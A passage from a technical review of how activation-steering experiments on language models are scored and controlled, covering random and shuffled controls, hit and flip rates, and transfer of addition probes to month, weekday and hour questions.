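| Random directions | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 |
| Main directions of variation | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 |
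| Shuffled pairs | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 |

The random directions raised the score by an average of 1.12, about a quarter of the real vector's effect, so zero would have been the wrong baseline. The shuffled controls came closest to the real effect because many of them pointed partly in the same direction as the real vector. A quarter had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with it, and all four that beat it were above 0.8.

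Using more pairs would not have solved this. Let dᵢ be the difference for pair i, n the number of pairs, and u the real direction, scaled to length 1. After random reversals, the average's component along u has a typical size of

(root mean square of dᵢ · u) / √n

while the length of the whole average is about

(root mean square of ‖dᵢ‖) / √n

The typical cosine similarity is the ratio of these two quantities, so √n cancels. For the vector against flattery, this ratio was 0.61, and the shuffled directions had a measured spread of 0.58. Anyone who uses shuffled probes as a control should therefore check how much their planes overlap with the real probe's plane.

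Beating random directions is a fairly weak test. In Luo and colleagues' data, controls with a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the real vector had 73 percent of its effect. This shows that the direction matters, but that many others would work nearly as well.

In Raj's experiments, random, shuffled and KL-matched controls all had average effects near zero, compared with 0.124 for the real vectors. The controls may have averaged near zero because Raj steered each behavior both up and down, so a disturbance that always favors the same answer helps in one direction and hurts in the other, much as it does with balanced targets.

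The number of controls limits how strong the evidence can be. If B is the number of control edits, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of controls at least as strong as the real edit) / (B + 1)

With 100 controls, p cannot fall below 1/101. Luo and colleagues compared three families of controls and corrected for this with Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest of three p-values by three. The smallest possible corrected p-value would then have been 3/101, or about 0.03, which is above the 0.01 threshold they had set. With 320 controls, it was 3/321, or about 0.009.

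### An example with 132 trials

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher picks twelve questions, one for each month as the original answer, and writes each of the other eleven months into each of them. This gives 12 × 11 = 132 trials. If the model guesses at random, the expected number of hits is 132/12 = 11, and the standard deviation is

√(132 × 1/12 × 11/12) ≈ 3.2

Suppose the edit produces 30 hits. This is about 6 standard deviations above the 11 expected from guessing. Guessing would produce 30 or more hits less than once in a million experiments.

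The result rules out guessing, but it doesn't show that the edit works well, since the hit rate is only 23 percent. If equally large rotations in random planes produce 24 hits, the real edit is ahead by only 6. The standard deviation of that difference is about 6.5 if the two sets of trials are independent, so the real plane may be no better than a random one.

The 132 trials also contain less information than 132 separate questions would. If some questions resist every edit, as "three months after January" nearly did, trials on the same question tend to succeed or fail together. This multiplies the variance of the hit rate by about

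1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of trials per question and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two trials on the same question. With m = 11 and ρ = 0.3, the variance is four times as large and the standard error doubles. The 95 percent range for the hit rate widens from 16–30 percent to about 8–37 percent, which reaches down almost to 1/12.

Adding questions would narrow this range far more than adding targets per question. Repeating a trial adds nothing if the model always picks its most probable token, because the result will be the same. To calculate the range from real data, the researcher can repeatedly resample whole questions, each with all its trials, and see how much the hit rate varies. Feucht and colleagues' month experiment has 3,456 trials, but these come from 288 questions with only 35 different sums.

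A hit rate also depends on how well the model does the rest of the task. If it often fails to convert a 6 into June, even a perfect edit will often miss. One can correct for this by calculating

(hit rate − chance) / (accuracy − chance)

which is 0 at chance and 1 if the edit works as well as the model's own sum. The accuracy has to come from questions whose real sums match the written values. In Yudin's replication, the hit rate for months was 66 percent at α = 10. With a chance level of 1/12 and Llama's overall accuracy of 65 percent, the corrected score is 1.01, which looks perfect. But if Yudin, like Feucht and colleagues, wrote only values from 1 to 12, the right comparison is Llama's accuracy on sums up to 12, which is 100 percent. The corrected score is then 0.63. Another possible ceiling is the hit rate from patching in the whole activation of a question that really has the written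 value as its sum.

### What other measures hide

Researchers also score steering in other ways. A *flip rate* counts every trial in which the answer changes, whatever it changes to. A *margin* is the difference between the log-probabilities of the intended and original answers. The following invented probabilities show how the measures can disagree when the original answer is July and the intended one is June:

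| Edit | June | July | August | Other months | Other words | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.02 | |
| A | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.02 | +2.7 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.02 | +2.1 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.96 | +6.2 |

Edit A nearly works, but it counts as a miss in the hit rate because July is still slightly more probable than the target month. Edit B counts as a flip, although the new answer is wrong. With twelve months, a model that guesses at random would flip 92 percent of the time, so a high flip rate may only mean that the edit has destroyed the calculation.

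Edit C has by far the best margin, but the model has almost stopped answering with months. A scorer that considers only the twelve months and picks the most probable would even count this edit as a hit. The total probability of all non-month words shows the shift away from months, but not whether the model moved toward the right month.

The margin detects effects too small to change the answer, which makes it useful but also easy to overrate. When Luo and colleagues tested their method on new factual claims, the steering vector for Qwen3-14B raised the average margin by 0.37 without significantly increasing the number of correct choices. The average margin can also rise while the margins on many individual questions fall. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* therefore also measures the share of questions on which steering pushes the model the wrong way.

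A margin may reflect the label on an answer instead of its content. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compares steering vectors with random vectors of the same length under several ways of labeling the answers. The average standardized effect was 4.9 with the original labels and about zero with the labels reversed. This is less of a problem for month questions because the model answers with the month's name rather than a letter that stands for it.

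For graded values such as years, researchers often use the squared error, as Emneby and colleagues did for birth decades. It penalizes near misses less than large ones, but it can hide how the probability is distributed. If the target is June and the model is equally likely to answer April or August, the squared error of the average answer is zero even though the model never answers June. Squared error also treats December and January as eleven months apart unless the researcher measures distance around the circle of months.

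A few large errors can also dominate the squared error. In Feucht and colleagues' patches from month questions into addition, a single answer of 114 instead of 14 would add as much squared error as 10,000 answers that are off by one. They counted both 14 and 114 as successes and got a success rate of over 60 percent. Counting both is reasonable for testing whether the model carries over the last two digits, but it is more lenient than an ordinary hit rate.

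Scoring only a fixed set of answers can also miss what happens when the model writes freely. Raj measured the probability of one answer relative to one alternative, then tested some of the same settings on open-ended questions, with another model rating the responses from 0 to 4. For flattery, the average rating moved in the steered direction, from 2.29 without steering to 1.35 when steered down and 2.77 when steered up. For false or made-up claims, the average rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whichever way Raj steered. Researchers should therefore base a hit rate for months on the word the model produces, and also report how much probability the model gives to anything other than the twelve months.

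### Flipping answers before step-by-step reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, used flip rates to test whether models settle on an answer before reasoning step by step. They tested five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence about sports is plausible. They averaged the activations at the last token before the reasoning, separately for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and "no", and used the difference between the two averages both as a probe and as a steering vector.

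To score the probe, they used the probability that it ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example, which is 0.5 for a useless probe:

| Task | Range across the five models |
|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 |
| Judging social behavior | 0.99–1.00 |
| Judging sports sentences | 0.81–0.96 |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 |

Reasoning also tended to help most on logical deduction, so the models may often have worked out those answers only while reasoning.

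Cox and colleagues then took questions that the models had answered correctly and added the vector at every token after the prompt, to push "yes" answers toward "no" and "no" answers toward "yes". As a control, they drew a new random vector for each question, with the same length as the real one and at right angles to it.

The real vector flipped more answers than the random control vectors for every model and task. But the control vectors also flipped many answers, and their flip rate generally leveled off near 50 percent as the strength increased. A model that picked "yes" or "no" at random would have about the same flip rate. A flip rate of 50 percent would therefore be weak evidence that the output follows the edit on these tasks, even though the unedited model had answered every question correctly. The gap between the real and control vectors was widest in the two largest models, mainly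 because the control vectors affected them less.

Testing steering in both directions matters because a disturbance that simply made the model favor "no" would flip nearly all the "yes" answers and hardly any of the "no" answers. If we tested only the "yes" answers, this bias would look like excellent steering.

The comparison with the control is somewhat uneven. Cox and colleagues tested the control on 50 questions per setting, including ones that the model had answered wrongly. The model was probably less sure of those answers, which would make them easier to flip and the control harder to beat. The sample is also small. With 50 usable answers, a flip rate of 50 percent has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 37 to 63 percent.

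The flip rates also exclude responses without a readable answer, which became more common at high strengths. For example, if 40 of 100 responses were readable and 30 of those had flipped, the flip rate would be 75 percent, even though the edit produced the intended answer in only 30 percent of trials. Cox and colleagues dropped settings with fewer than 20 readable answers and plotted the failures separately, but the remaining flip rates still count only readable answers.

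To see what the flipped answers looked like, they had another model judge the reasoning. They checked the judge's consistency on a random sample of 200 flipped responses, which it had classified as follows:

| Reasoning in the flipped response | Number |
|---|---|
| False statements, and the answer doesn't follow | 108 |
| False statements that support the answer | 47 |
| True statements, but the answer doesn't follow | 40 |
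| Sound, which must be a misclassification | 5 |

The judge gave the same label the second time in 81.5 percent of cases. Over half of these flips came with reasoning that was wrong in both respects, and such flips became more common as steering strength increased. Cox and colleagues cite the second group as evidence against general confusion, since a model has to reason fairly well to invent facts that support a particular answer. This argument is good for those responses, but a flip rate counts all the groups equally.

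They also tried the method on GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason before answering. On the anachronism task, its probe scored above 0.9, but steering flipped hardly more answers than the control did.

Even where the real vector clearly beats the control, the flips don't show that it changed a decision the model had already made, because Cox and colleagues kept adding the vector while the model wrote its final answer. Part of the effect may come from making "yes" or "no" more probable at that moment. They suggest stopping the edit before the final answer to separate the two explanations.

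## Steering one task with a probe trained on another

When a researcher trains a probe on month questions and uses it to steer the model's answers to month questions, the probe may detect the wording of the questions, or the month the model is about to output, instead of a sum. Training the probe on a different task rules out some of these explanations. Feucht and colleagues trained their probes only on addition and used them to steer answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours.

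### The four tasks

They asked Llama-3.1-8B about every combination of starting point and offset, with offsets of up to two full cycles. The addition task was "a+b=" with both numbers from 1 to 100. This table gives the model's accuracy without any edit:

| Task | Questions | All questions | Sum stays within the first cycle | Sum goes past it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 288 | 65.3% | 100% | 55.0% |
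| Weekdays | 98 | 71.4% | 95.2% | 64.9% |
| Hours | 1,152 | 70.8% | 100% | 60.6% |
| Addition | 10,000 | 97.2% | | |

The model's accuracy on months falls sharply when the answer passes December, to 68 percent in the second cycle and 31 percent in the third. If the model found its answers by moving around a circle of months, passing December would be no harder than passing June. The wrong answers are also often off by the same number of months. This is what one would expect from a model that adds correctly and then makes mistakes converting large sums into months.

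The model doesn't seem to have a general skill at modular arithmetic that it applies to the calendar. When Feucht and colleagues asked it directly for (a + b) mod 12, over the same range of sums, it did worse than on the month questions.

### Steering with the addition probes

The researchers first used the addition probes to read activations from the other three tasks, at the last token after layer 18. The readings fell on circles of period 2, 5 and 10, although the probes had never seen a calendar question. The researchers then steered each question to every value in a fixed range:

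| Task | Written values | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0 to 6 | 686 |
| Months | 1 to 12 | 3,456 |
| Hours | 0 to 23 | 27,648 |
| Addition, with both numbers from 0 to 10 | 0 to 23 | 2,904 |

In all four tasks, the average probabilities form a strong diagonal, so the model tends to give the answer that the written value implies. But the paper doesn't report a hit rate or chance level for steering, break the results down by period, or compare them with rotations in random planes. In Yudin's replication at the same α, described earlier, the hit rates on weekdays and months are well above uniform guessing.

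The researchers partly tuned the method on the calendar tasks, using them to choose the periods and the numbering of the weekdays. Neither choice is likely to have produced the diagonals, but only the directions and their angles transferred from addition without adjustment.

### Moving a sum between tasks

Steering writes in a value the researcher constructed, whereas patching copies one the model computed, at its natural size. Feucht and colleagues patched sums from addition prompts into calendar questions, within the combined DAS subspaces of the two tasks. For example, patching in the sum from "6+8=" should change the answer to any month question to February, because 14 is two past December (month 12).

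At layer 18, these patches made the model give the predicted answer at least 40 percent of the time on each calendar task. On months, they did so about as often as the model correctly answers ordinary questions with similar sums. They did not make the model answer a month or weekday question with the number 14.

In the other direction, the patches from month questions into addition described earlier succeeded over 60 percent of the time and never made the model answer with a month. Month questions with sums of 9 and 21 both have the answer September, but after patching, the model gave different numbers for them. The activation at layer 18 therefore holds more than the coming answer, since a direction that represented only "September" would be the same for both sums.

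On the hours task, the model converts the full sum to an hour between the middle and later layers. Patches from the middle layers carried the full sum into the addition prompt, while patches from later layers carried the hour.

DAS, trained separately on each task, also found the result in the same place. Patching the result just after the layer-18 MLP worked on 85 percent of test pairs for months, 98 percent for weekdays, 94 percent for hours and 97 percent for addition. Around this layer, the subspaces for different tasks overlapped far more than random subspaces do. The tasks are less alike just before the MLP, where DAS could isolate the starting point and the offset on at least 93 percent of pairs in every calendar task, but the two numbers in an addition prompt on only 62 and 64 percent.

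### Neurons that all four tasks use

The directions could transfer because the same neurons write to them in every task. Each neuron in a Llama MLP has three weight vectors, called gate (g), up (u) and down (d), and it adds this vector to the residual stream:

SiLU(g · h) × (u · h) × d

SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. The neuron therefore multiplies two readings of the activation h and writes the product along the direction d.

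For every neuron in layer 18, Feucht and colleagues measured how much of d lies in each task's DAS subspace for the result, on the same 0-to-1 scale as for the probes. They kept neurons that scored above 0.4, where a random direction would score about √(16/4,096), or 0.06, in a 16-dimensional subspace. This left 28 neurons for addition, 26 for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays. All the neurons for hours, months and weekdays are among the 28 for addition, except one hours neuron.

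These 28 make up about 0.2 percent of the layer's neurons. The researchers switched them off, reversed their signs, or switched off all the others in the layer. The calendar figures here are for offsets of up to one cycle:

| Task | No change | Only the 28 left on | The 28 switched off | Signs reversed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 20.4% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 14.6% | 8.3% |
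| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 16.3% | 4.2% |
| Addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 3.0% | 0.5% |

Removing the 28 neurons hurt performance far more than removing all the others. It also lowered accuracy on new wordings, from 51 to 34 percent on questions about a birthday some months away and from 86 to 48 percent on a question about military time. But without the 28, the model still did much better than guessing, so other parts of the network must help.

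The neurons fall into groups by period. For example, those in the period-5 group respond in a pattern that repeats every five numbers and write to the plane of the period-5 probes. For "four hours after 18:00", their outputs add up to a vector that points roughly to the phase of 22.

Multiplying two readings is useful here because a wave of the sum can be built from products of waves of the two inputs:

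cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

On the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons have a gate that responds mainly to one input and an up vector that responds mainly to the other. One neuron's gate responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and its up vector responds when the offset leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. Their product is large when the starting hour is 15 and the offset is 6, and the sum, 21, also leaves a remainder of 1. On addition prompts, the gate and up vector of all 28 neurons each respond to a mix of the two inputs, so the shared neurons don't work in exactly the same way on every task.

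### Adding without the circle of months

Llama represents the twelve months in a circle, but probes can't find it reliably at the last token until several layers after the addition.

Not finding the circle at layer 18 is fairly weak evidence that it isn't there, because the search covered only the five directions in which the activations vary most. The patches are better evidence, because 9 and 21 would be the same point on a circle of twelve months, and the model could not have recovered two different numbers from that point.

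### What transfer rules out

Addition prompts contain no month names, and the model never answers them with a month. Probes trained on these prompts therefore can't have learned the direction for the word "June", learned a pattern in the phrase "months after", or memorized any of the 288 month questions.

The same written value also has to produce different answers in different tasks. Writing a 6 should give "6" in an addition prompt, June in a month question, 06:00 in an hour question and, with Saturday as 0, Friday in a weekday question. A direction that only made one word more probable could not produce all four answers.

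However, the sum in an addition prompt is also the answer, so a probe trained at the equals sign can't distinguish "the sum is 6" from "the next token is 6". It may have found a direction that favors the token "6" late in the network, along with other words the model associates with that number, such as "June". This is plausible because the vectors Llama uses to score output tokens link weekdays to numbers. For example, the vector for Tuesday is more similar to the vector for 16 than to the vector for any other number up to 30.

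Steering alone doesn't show whether the model converts a sum into a month or merely associates the two, because the researchers never wrote a value larger than 12 into a month question. Writing 6 should lead to June in either case. Writing 18 and getting June would be more convincing evidence of conversion. Their patches did include sums above 12, and a simple association between 14 and February is unlikely. The hours task is the least informative of the three on this question because its answers are themselves numbers, so a general push toward the written number would look just like a changed sum.

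The patches and the shared neurons are better evidence for a common sum than the steering is, although Goodfire concludes that "the proof is in the steering". All the evidence comes from one model and from questions that involve adding forward. Feucht and colleagues didn't test questions such as "What month is four months before July?" or study how the model converts the sum into a month.

### Sharpening the circles

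Some of the same researchers have since used addition probes to improve the model's answers. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) extended the month questions to sums of up to 96, where Llama-3.1-8B gets only 36.3 percent right. They trained a small set of extra weights on questions with sums of up to 24. In one version, standard training on the correct answers raised accuracy over all the questions to 71.9 percent. It also sharpened the circles for the sum, raising R² by an average of 0.23 for the base-ten periods but only about 0.04 for other periods.

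In the other version, they didn't use the answers and trained the weights only to move the activations at layer 18 closer to ideal positions on circles for the starting month and the offset. These circles lay in planes they had found with addition probes. Accuracy rose to 73.3 percent, so the planes from addition are good enough to specify how the activations for months should look.

But when Todd and colleagues copied the improved components in these planes back into the original model, accuracy rose only from 36.3 to 37.3 percent. Patching a random subspace of the same size had the same negligible effect. Patching the 16 directions in which the two models differed most recovered most of the improvement, so the training must have changed something important outside the planes.

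This doesn't contradict the steering results, because the patch covered the starting month and the offset rather than the sum. The earlier patches into addition also showed that the original model often has the right sum even when its answer is wrong, and better inputs can't fix a mistake that comes after the addition.

### Transfer between wordings

A less demanding test is whether a direction still works when only the task's wording changes. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, ran this test on *function vectors*, steering vectors that make a model perform a task without being shown examples. Nadaf computed each vector by subtracting the average activation after 15 incorrect examples from the average after 15 correct ones. The study covered six models and 12 tasks, each with eight wordings, such as "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =". Nadaf applied the vector from each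 wording to the other seven, giving 4,032 pairs in total.

In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy usually changed little:

| Task | Same wording | Other wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Opposites | 74% | 74% |
| Plurals | 85% | 89% |
| Past tense | 89% | 79% |
| Capital cities | 67% | 63% |
| English to Spanish | 83% | 66% |

These figures are for the best layer and strength, which probably makes both columns look somewhat better than they should. Still, the vector can't simply be pushing the model toward particular answers, because adding the same vector produces a different opposite for each word. Steering a month question to 6 always aims at June, so that test can't rule out a simple push. But Nadaf only changed the wording, while the addition probes were tested on a different kind of question.

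The best predictor of transfer was how well a vector worked on its own wording, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.93 across models. The similarity between the vectors for two wordings was a poor predictor. Its correlation with accuracy ranged from −0.20 to 0.13, and once Nadaf controlled for the task, it explained at most another 1.1 percent of the variance.

Nadaf also counted 4,616 cases in Llama-3.1-8B where two vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.8 but accuracy was below 40 percent. This count is weaker evidence than it seems, because there are only 672 pairs of wordings for the model. The count must include the same pairs several times, presumably at different layers, and a vector can fail at a layer simply because steering doesn't work there. The task of spelling words backward is a clearer example, because its eight vectors were more similar to one another than those of any other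 task but hardly worked in most models.

### Shared failures in robot control

Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, found a better predictor in models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. For each task, they recorded activations from 15 attempts and computed one covariance matrix R for the successes and another for the failures. They turned each into a filter,

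C = R(R + a⁻²I)⁻¹

which multiplies the activation by λ/(λ + a⁻²) along a direction with variance λ. The constant a sets how much variance a direction needs to pass through. They combined the two filters into one that keeps directions prominent in successes but not in failures, and partly applied it to the activations while the robot worked.

To test transfer, they used the filter from one task on another within the same benchmark. They compared the change in the success rate with the overlap between the two tasks' failure filters, which they defined as

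tr(C_source C_target) / tr(C_source²)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The correlation was 0.30 on LIBERO, a benchmark with ten kitchen tasks, and 0.49 on seven tasks from another benchmark, RoboCasa. The overlap between success filters had no clear relationship with transfer, with correlations below 0.13 in size.

This makes sense if two tasks fail in similar ways, because a filter that suppresses the failures of one should then help with the other. But the correlations are modest, with the overlap explaining about 9 percent of the variance on LIBERO and 24 percent on RoboCasa, and pairs that share a task aren't independent. Successful activations from different tasks clustered together, so their overlap may not vary enough to predict anything, which could explain the lack of a relationship for successes.

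Miao and colleagues report that a filter trained on another task sometimes worked better than the task's own, but their figures don't allow a fair comparison. For a task involving cheese and butter, they report that a filter from another task raised the success rate by 80 percentage points. In their main experiment, the unsteered model already succeeded 60 percent of the time, so its success rate could have risen by at most 40 points. The transfer test must therefore have used a different baseline.

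### Reasoning directions that don't transfer

The rotation experiments by Mehrafarin and Konstas show that a probe trained on one task can read a variable in another task without being able to steer it there. Their probes predicted which activations from step-by-step reasoning would produce the correct answer when patched into a run without reasoning. Probes applied to a task they weren't trained on did better than chance for 587 of the 600 ordered pairs of tasks, in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the average score for Llama was 0.71 between tasks of the same type, such as two logic tasks, and 0.65 between tasks of different types.

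Steering didn't even transfer between questions within a task. In Qwen, rotating the activation toward each question's own direction raised accuracy from 52 to 86 percent, but rotating it toward the task's average direction gave 50 percent, similar to the earlier result for Llama. Mehrafarin and Konstas computed the average from the same questions they tested it on, which made this an easy test. They also trained a model to predict each question's direction from its prompt, but steering with the predicted directions didn't improve accuracy either.

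If each question's direction works because it contains that question's answer, averaging the directions would remove the part that makes them work. A probe can predict success using only what successful activations have in common.

### Does geometric similarity predict transfer?

Similarity between two steering directions is a poor guide to whether one can replace the other. Raj tested this by steering one behavior, such as flattery, and measuring its effect on another. With seven behaviors, seven depths and four models, there were 1,176 measurements. All the edits were equally large relative to the activations they changed. The table compares the results with those of the other studies:

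| Study | What was similar | Correlation with transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Nadaf | Vectors for two wordings of a task | −0.20 to 0.13 |
| Raj | Vectors for two behaviors, with direction of effect | 0.29 |
| Raj | The same vectors, size of effect only | 0.04 |
| Miao and colleagues | Failure filters for two tasks | 0.30 and 0.49 |
| Miao and colleagues | Success filters for two tasks | between −0.13 and 0.13 |

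Raj's 0.29 is unlikely to be a coincidence, since none of the other 5,039 ways of assigning the seven behavior labels gave as strong a relationship. But it means only that similar vectors tend to change a behavior in the same direction. Their similarity barely predicts the size of the change.

Mehrafarin and Konstas's data show that rotating toward two very similar averages can have very different effects. In Llama, the average of the activations that recovered a question's correct answer and the average of those that didn't had a typical cosine similarity of 0.89. Rotating toward the first gave 80 percent accuracy, while rotating toward the second gave 9 percent. Activations from the same chain of reasoning have a lot in common, so their cosine similarity is high even though the small remaining difference determines the answer.

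The overlap that Feucht and colleagues measured between the addition probes and the DAS subspaces is more useful because it shows how much of an edit lies along directions that can affect the target task.

A simplified calculation shows how much overlap is necessary. Suppose the addition probes read a circle in one plane, and the model answers month questions using a circle of radius r in another. Each axis of the first plane has a cosine similarity of c with the matching axis of the second and is perpendicular to the other. Assume that the probe weights have length 1, the constants are zero, and nothing else in the activation affects the readings. If the old phase is θ₀, the component the model uses for month questions is r u(θ₀), where u(θ) = (cos θ, sin θ).

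The probes see only a fraction c of this component, so they read c r u(θ₀). Steering replaces this reading with αc r u(θ), and only a fraction c of the change carries over to the plane that the month questions use. The component there becomes

(1 − c²) r u(θ₀) + αc² r u(θ)

The new value outweighs the old one if αc² is greater than 1 − c². This table shows the new part's length divided by the old part's:

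| Cosine similarity c | α = 1 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.3 | 43 |
| 0.7 | 0.96 | 9.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 3.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.99 |

With α = 1, the planes need a cosine similarity above 0.71 for the new value to outweigh the old one, but with α = 10, just over 0.30 is enough. Feucht and colleagues' steering could therefore have worked even if the planes for addition and months matched poorly. Repeating the transfer at several values of α would show how closely the planes match, because steering should fail sooner with a poor match as α falls toward 1.

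## Telling a changed internal value from a pushed answer

A researcher might change the sum in a month question from 7 to 6 and find that the model answers June. The edit may have changed the number the model computes from, or it may only have made the word "June" more likely, and the hit rate is the same either way.

To find out whether an edit changed the model's internal value or only pushed its answer, the researcher can change what the model has to do next with that value. If the model uses the edited value, its answer should change as the task's rule requires. If the edit only favors one word, the model should keep giving that word whatever the next step is.

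Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, saw edits fail in this way in Mamba models, which carry information from token to token in a running memory instead of using attention. In one example, the model has to identify a country and then name its language. Replacing Brazil with Mexico should change the answer to Spanish. But edits on such two-step questions often made the model output the new concept, here "Mexico". Anyone who checked only whether "Mexico" had become more likely would have counted this as a success.

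A later step can also show whether two activations hold the same value. Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, give the example of two program states that return the same number now but would return different numbers after one more instruction. They stored each activation before choosing the instruction, so the activation couldn't contain information about it. They then compressed the activations into short codes that predict the model's responses to many instructions, and copied these codes from one run into another. The copied state had the intended effect in 91 percent of cases. An edit to one value should also leave the others unchanged, and 88 percent of the values that should have stayed the same did. Both figures depend on which instructions the researchers tried, and a new instruction could reveal a difference that those did not.

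### A task with a known rule

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) built a puzzle in which every edit has exactly one correct consequence. The puzzle has eight possible states, and its moves follow the multiplication rules of a mathematical group. The model reads a starting state and a list of moves, and reports the state after each move.

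One version uses the quaternion group, whose elements are 1, i, j, k and their negatives. Each move multiplies the current state from the left by i, j, −i or −j. The rules include

i² = j² = −1, ij = k, ji = −k

Starting from 1, the move i followed by j leads to −k, while j followed by i leads to k. The order of the moves changes only the sign. A model can find the letter by counting the moves, but it has to track their order to find the sign, which Shih and colleagues call the hidden bit.

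The other version uses the eight symmetries of a square, its rotations and reflections. Each state also has a visible part with four values and a hidden bit, but the moves change the bit differently. Multiplying by j twice flips the sign in the quaternion group, while the matching move in the square's group is a reflection, and doing it twice returns the square to its starting position.

Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write out the state after every move, using one token for the visible part and one for the hidden bit. They then gave the model a correct written trace up to some state and edited the activation at the hidden bit's token before layer 12. The token itself stayed the same. To change k to −k, for example, the edit is

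h ← h + P(μ(−k) − μ(k))

where μ is the average activation for a state and P is the projection onto a 16-dimensional subspace built from the differences between such averages. The text still reads k, but the activation should now represent −k.

The correct next state depends on both the edited state and the next move:

| Next move | From k | From −k |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply by i | −j | j |
| Multiply by j | i | −i |

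An edit that only favored a plus sign would give the right sign after the first move and the wrong one after the second.

### Swapping the next move

After the edit, the model's next hidden bit agreed with the edited state in 80 percent of trials with the quaternion group and 91 percent with the square's symmetry group. Agreement was only about 2 percent for control edits of the same rank, made either in a random subspace or perpendicular to the probe's subspace.

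This 2 percent is well below what guessing would give. Flipping the hidden bit before a move always flips it afterward too, so an edit that does nothing scores close to zero and one that makes the model guess scores 50 percent. With 400 trials per test, the real edits score clearly above both.

In the first of two further controls, Shih and colleagues kept the edited state and swapped the next move for another, using only cases in which the two moves lead to different hidden bits. The share of predictions matching the move in the prompt exceeded the share matching the alternative by 0.57 for the quaternion group and 0.68 for the square's group. Because the bit has only two values, about 79 and 84 percent of predictions followed the move in the prompt. A constant push toward one bit would have given a gap of about zero.

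The other control tests whether the new activation carries an already computed answer. The researchers inserted the new state from a single real run instead of using averages, and chose a run whose next bit differed from the correct one for the run being edited. The model followed the current move in 80 percent of quaternion trials and 90 percent of square trials. In the rest, it followed the other run's continuation.

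*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) describes an experiment without such a conflict. The experiment swaps activations between prompts that have the same last input but different intermediate states. At the earliest position, the answer changed to the one implied by the new state in 90 percent of cases. But because the last input was the same, the run that supplied the activation also had this answer, so copying the answer would have looked the same as changing the state. Copying is less likely because the effect had almost vanished by the fifth reasoning step, whereas a finished answer should be easier to find at later steps.

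In the puzzle, a flipped bit stays flipped through every move, so the results would look the same whether the model computed the next bit from the edited state or computed it from the original state and then reversed it. However, the edit doesn't depend on the next move, so the model still has to combine the edit with the move, which a constant push on the output can't do.

The researchers repeated the main tests on a second model, Mistral-7B. Agreement was 93 and 94 percent, and the gaps in the two controls were between 0.84 and 0.89.

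Training on written states was essential. Agreement stayed near 50 percent in the original Qwen model and in a version trained on the same moves but only on final answers. For the square's group, probes could read the next hidden bit from both models with about 75 percent accuracy, but editing the current bit didn't control the next one. The low agreement doesn't show that these models use some other internal state, because a model that can't do the task has no correct next step to redirect.

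Shih and colleagues also let the trained Qwen model write its own trace and kept only runs that were correct up to the edit:

| Model writes its own trace | Quaternion group | Square's group |
|---|---|---|
| Runs kept | 46% | 77% |
| Next bit follows the edit | 66% | 90% |
| Final answer follows the edit | 72% | 85% |

The quaternion result missed the preset threshold of 70 percent for the next bit. Still, the edit affected the final answer, which suggests that the model carried the changed value through several steps.

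They also looked for the attention connections through which the model reads the edited value. In the quaternion task, blocking a single connection in layer 22 removed 94 percent of the edit's effect, measured as the model's preference for the edited continuation over the original one. In the square task, blocking any single connection removed at most 24 percent, but blocking four together removed 69 percent. One direction was enough to edit the value in the quaternion task, and two were enough in the square task.

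### Function vectors at their natural size

Shih and colleagues then tested whether function vectors change an internal value in the same way. They gave a model ten examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, and averaged the outputs of a few influential attention heads over 45 prompts. They added the resulting vector to prompts whose examples had mismatched answers, such as "dog" followed by "gato", the Spanish word for "cat".

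If the vector recreates the model's natural representation of the task, patching in the activation from the matching prompt with correct examples should work at the layer where the vector works. The vector should also work when its length is at most that of the natural change, which is the difference between the activations for the correct and mismatched prompts.

They tested past tenses in Qwen2.5-7B, adding the vector after layer 7, and Spanish translation in Llama-3.1-8B, adding it after layer 8. For each of 64 new prompts per model, they measured how much the edit raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one. In the table, 1 stands for the gain from patching in the correct prompt's activations at the final token in every remaining layer:

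| Edit | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct activation, every remaining layer | 1 | 1 |
| Correct activation, one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector, full size | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Function vector, natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Natural change, lengthened to the function vector's size | 0.61 | −0.10 |
| Another task's function vector, same size | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| Random direction, same size | 0.18 | −0.32 |

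Both predictions failed. The effective vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. At the natural size, they had almost no effect. Patching in the natural activation at one layer also had almost no effect.

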